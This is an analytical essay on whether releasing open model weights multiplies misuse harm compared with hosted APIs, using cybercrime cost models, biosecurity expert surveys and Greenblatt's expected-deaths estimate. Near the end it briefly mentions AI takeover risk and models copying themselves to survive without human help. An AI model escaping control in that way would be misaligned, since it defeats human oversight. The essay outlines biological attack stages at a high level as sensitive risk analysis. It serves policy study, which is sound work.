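| How the developer hosts Heron | Exposure ratio (*r*) | Limit for weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | 2 | 61% | 9 points |
| Filtered API | 3.3–4.4 | 52–55% | 15–18 points |
| Vetted users only | 22–2,000 | 15–38% | 32–55 points |

The 20-point margin in the opening section corresponds to a ratio of about 5.4. That would be enough if the developer hosted Heron on a filtered API, but far too small if it gave only vetted users access to the model.

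Open weights should be compared with the form in which the developer hosts its most capable model. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so comparing open weights with a public API would have understated the margin. A company that wants a narrow margin has a reason to use the public API for the comparison.

A developer can avoid picking one form of release as the reference by applying the same harm limit to every form. Under a $1 billion limit, it could put a model on a public API if the model would add no more than $1 billion of harm there. It could publish the weights only if the model would add no more than $0.5 billion of harm on a public API. For vetted access, that public-API figure would be roughly $210 billion, assuming the same mix of attacks.

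### Why half the harm is not half the capability

If publishing the weights doubles the harm, the developer can offset the increase by publishing models that are only slightly less capable. In Heron's case, a drop from 70% to 61% at each of the five stages is enough to halve the harm, because the losses compound.

The cybercrime estimate has the opposite problem. Anterola and colleagues vary the model's capability in only two of the ten kinds of attack, ransomware and data theft against large companies. If *p* is the share of simulated network attacks that the model completes, the annual harm on a public API is about

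$49.9 billion + $30 billion × *p*.

| Completed attacks | Public API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| 2 in 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion | $111.8 billion |
| 0 in 10 | $49.9 billion | $99.8 billion |

Lowering *p* to zero removes only 27% of the harm, so no margin in completed attacks can offset a multiplier of 2.00. A model that never completes the attack would still do more harm as open weights than a Mythos-level model on a public API.

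This happens because the calculation leaves phishing and the other common crimes at the level assumed for Mythos Preview. A much weaker model would probably also be less useful to a phisher. To find the limit for weights, a developer would need to know how each kind of crime varies with capability. The two changes made here cover barely a quarter of the total.

The estimate in the bottom row suggests that open-weight models that cannot complete the attack, which are already public, may have raised global cybercrime by about a fifth. Researchers could in principle check this, but an increase of that size would be hard to detect because estimates of the baseline range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since people can already download such models, the estimates imply that publishing Mythos-level weights would add about $36 billion rather than the full $135.8 billion.

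Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all, not on these dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can do so using up to 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success meets that condition.

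The threshold is the same for every form of release. A developer couldn't set a lower one for open weights by counting completed attacks, because that number can't go below zero. It could instead count the average number of steps, or require that the model still fail with a larger token budget.

### What supports the multiplier of 2.00

The estimated harm from open weights ranges from $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion a year, depending on the estimate of global cybercrime. This uncertainty cancels out when a developer compares two forms of release, because both totals rise or fall together. The margin depends on the multipliers, which have the weakest support of any part of the model.

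Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers as their own priors, meaning starting estimates based on judgement, and cite no measurements for them. They do give a formula:

multiplier = access × capability × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage.

Access is how easily an attacker can obtain the model, capability is how much of the model's ability remains available, and speed is how much work the attacker can do with it. Leakage covers routes such as theft. The paper doesn't give the values that produce 2.00 for open weights.

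Small changes in these values make a large difference. If leakage is negligible and publication raises each of the other four factors by 20% relative to a public API, the multiplier is 1.2^4, or about 2.1. If publication raises each by 50%, the multiplier is about 5.1. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but the second implies more than twice as much harm.

Using 2.00 for every attacker is also crude. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A government with the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, for example, gains much more from the download than a criminal without that hardware. Zhang doesn't convert the six attributes into multipliers or decide how much risk is acceptable.

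The annual figures also don't account for how long each form of release lasts. If a developer retires a hosted model after one year but attackers use the published weights for three, an annual multiplier of 2.00 means the open-weight release causes six times as much total harm.

Investigators could start to measure the multiplier by recording which kind of model attackers use. Suppose open-weight models account for 20% of all AI use and 40% of AI-assisted attacks. Attacks per unit of use would be about 2.7 times as common with open-weight models as with hosted ones. This comparison would need adjusting for differences in capability. Even good records might underestimate the multiplier, because attackers who run their own copies are harder to identify.

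### Counting what defenders gain

Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. They acknowledge that this makes their total too high, especially for phishing and other common crimes, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented half of the added harm from those crimes, the total for a public API would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain.

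These adjustments change the total but say little about the margin, which depends on whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose defenders use the hosted model to prevent $30 billion of harm, leaving a net harm of $37.9 billion. Publishing the weights doubles the gross harm to $135.8 billion, and the result depends on how much more harm defenders can then prevent:

| Harm that defenders prevent with open weights | Net harm | Compared with a public API |
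|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $105.8 billion | 2.8 times |
| $60 billion | $75.8 billion | 2 times |
| $90 billion | $45.8 billion | 1.2 times |

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 breach shows that open weights can help when hosted models refuse, but one case isn't enough to determine which row is most accurate.

### Four dimensions without a number

Tse and colleagues consider many of the same factors without multiplying them together. They set thresholds by judging four dimensions:

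- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model, including whether anyone oversees it. After publication, it can be almost anywhere.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. Published weights reach everyone from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means worst-case capability.
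- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions create more risk than the fourth can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment less controlled and adds possible attackers, which is why Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights. They don't quantify how much lower it should be. They recommend a holistic judgement but don't say how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

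The dimensions overlap with the terms in the harm equation. Threat source affects the number of attempts, capability affects the chance of success, and the environment affects the multiplier. Resilience can lower both the chance of success and the harm per success. The main difference is that Anterola and colleagues compare every model with the same $1 billion, while Tse and colleagues let the acceptable level of risk rise as defences improve.

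Better defences narrow the margin only if they work especially well against people using open weights. If they halve the harm from every attack, a developer can raise its limits for both hosting and publication, but open weights remain twice as exposed as a public API. In biology, DNA screening could narrow the margin because it can stop an attacker whose model no longer refuses anything.

Resilience also varies between countries. Tse and colleagues refer to the society that receives the model, but published weights reach all societies at once. A developer that judged resilience by a country with good hospitals and strong cybersecurity could set a limit too high for less resilient countries.

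### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the harm equation to biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to calculate a figure. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to count attempts and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot observe any of the equation's three terms, and experts have to estimate how well a hypothetical attacker would do.

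They divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. Language models currently help most with the first stage, where their test scores are already close to the maximum. The later stages depend more on materials and hands-on laboratory skill. If a model raises the chance of success at the first stage from 50% to 100%, it can at most double the chance that the whole attack works.

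The later stages may be less of a barrier than they look, because an attacker may have other routes. Someone who can't synthesise a pathogen might obtain a natural sample. If an attacker has three independent ways to acquire a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Laboratory automation could also weaken these barriers over time.

The best available evidence on whole attacks comes from Anthropic's trials, which tested whether a model improves experts' plans. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic set in advance as a warning level. The trials were small, and outsiders can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues might use the same factor as a future threshold, but only if the improvement came from the later stages.

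Surveys offer another way to estimate the risk. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median answers were:

| Scenario | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
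| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The last two rows give a rough limit on the multiplier. The precautions reduce the added risk from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, a factor of 9.5. Some of that reduction comes from DNA screening, which would also work against people using open weights. If every measure helps, the survey shows only that keeping the weights closed accounts for a factor between 1 and 9.5.

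Forecasters also disagree widely about the starting risk. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate for the chance of a similar outbreak was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

In mid-2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt directly estimated the expected harm from open weights in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* For models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, Greenblatt estimates, with great uncertainty, that releasing the weights would lead to about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping the models hosted behind strong safeguards.

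Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt puts the increase in the annual chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, so the estimate requires an increase of about 0.33%, or pandemics that are worse on average than COVID-19. On the forum LessWrong, one reader asked where the 0.1% came from and thought it was too low, and another pointed out that terrorists rarely try to cause as much damage as they could.

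The estimate is roughly consistent with the expert survey. An added risk of 0.95 percentage points gives 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average epidemic kills about 10.5 million people. The survey covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so it doesn't show whether that average is realistic.

Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 100 to 1,000 times the $1 billion benchmark. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, but not once AI can help experts develop new weapons.

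### Why release might still be worth it

On those figures alone, Greenblatt would oppose publishing the weights. To outweigh the expected harm, the ordinary economic benefits would have to raise world output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with hosting the same model, and Greenblatt doubts they would. But Greenblatt thinks publication probably does more good than harm overall, because it could help prevent an AI takeover.

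Researchers outside the large companies can use open weights to study a model's internal workings and retrain it however they like. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. Greenblatt estimates a 30% chance of an AI takeover and expects AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average, counting all causes. For a population of 8.2 billion, that is more than 1.6 billion expected deaths. Publishing the weights for a year would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced expected deaths by 0.006%.

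Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be confident of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which would probably increase the danger. If that added danger were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, the conclusion would reverse.

The benefit also depends on whether researchers need the largest models. One commenter on LessWrong argued that safety researchers had barely used the full weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and mostly worked with much smaller models. If so, a developer could keep its most capable weights private and still provide most of the research benefit. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would move to larger ones. In the post, Greenblatt also accepts that the case for publication would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers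 better access to hosted models.

Greenblatt's argument still implies a capability limit for releasing weights, but a higher one than the biology estimate alone would suggest. Greenblatt expects publication to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by around 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that significantly speed up biological weapons research would probably also be too dangerous to publish. Below these levels, Greenblatt would not campaign for or against publication, but would press companies to keep their existing safety commitments.

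In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander reaches a similar position for a more political reason. He expects governments to do little about open models until they cause visible harm, and then to act quickly. He thinks trying to ban them beforehand would use up political support that safety advocates need for other causes. He is therefore willing to accept billions of dollars in damage from hacking as a warning that would lead to restrictions.

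This argument suits cybercrime better than biology, because losses from hacking accumulate over many incidents. If publication adds a 0.33% annual chance of a pandemic, there is about a 97% chance that ten years will pass without one, and those years could look safe. Alexander replies that AI would probably make small biological attacks more effective before it made huge ones possible, but concedes that such attacks may be too rare to give timely warning. Even a timely warning would only help governments restrict later models.
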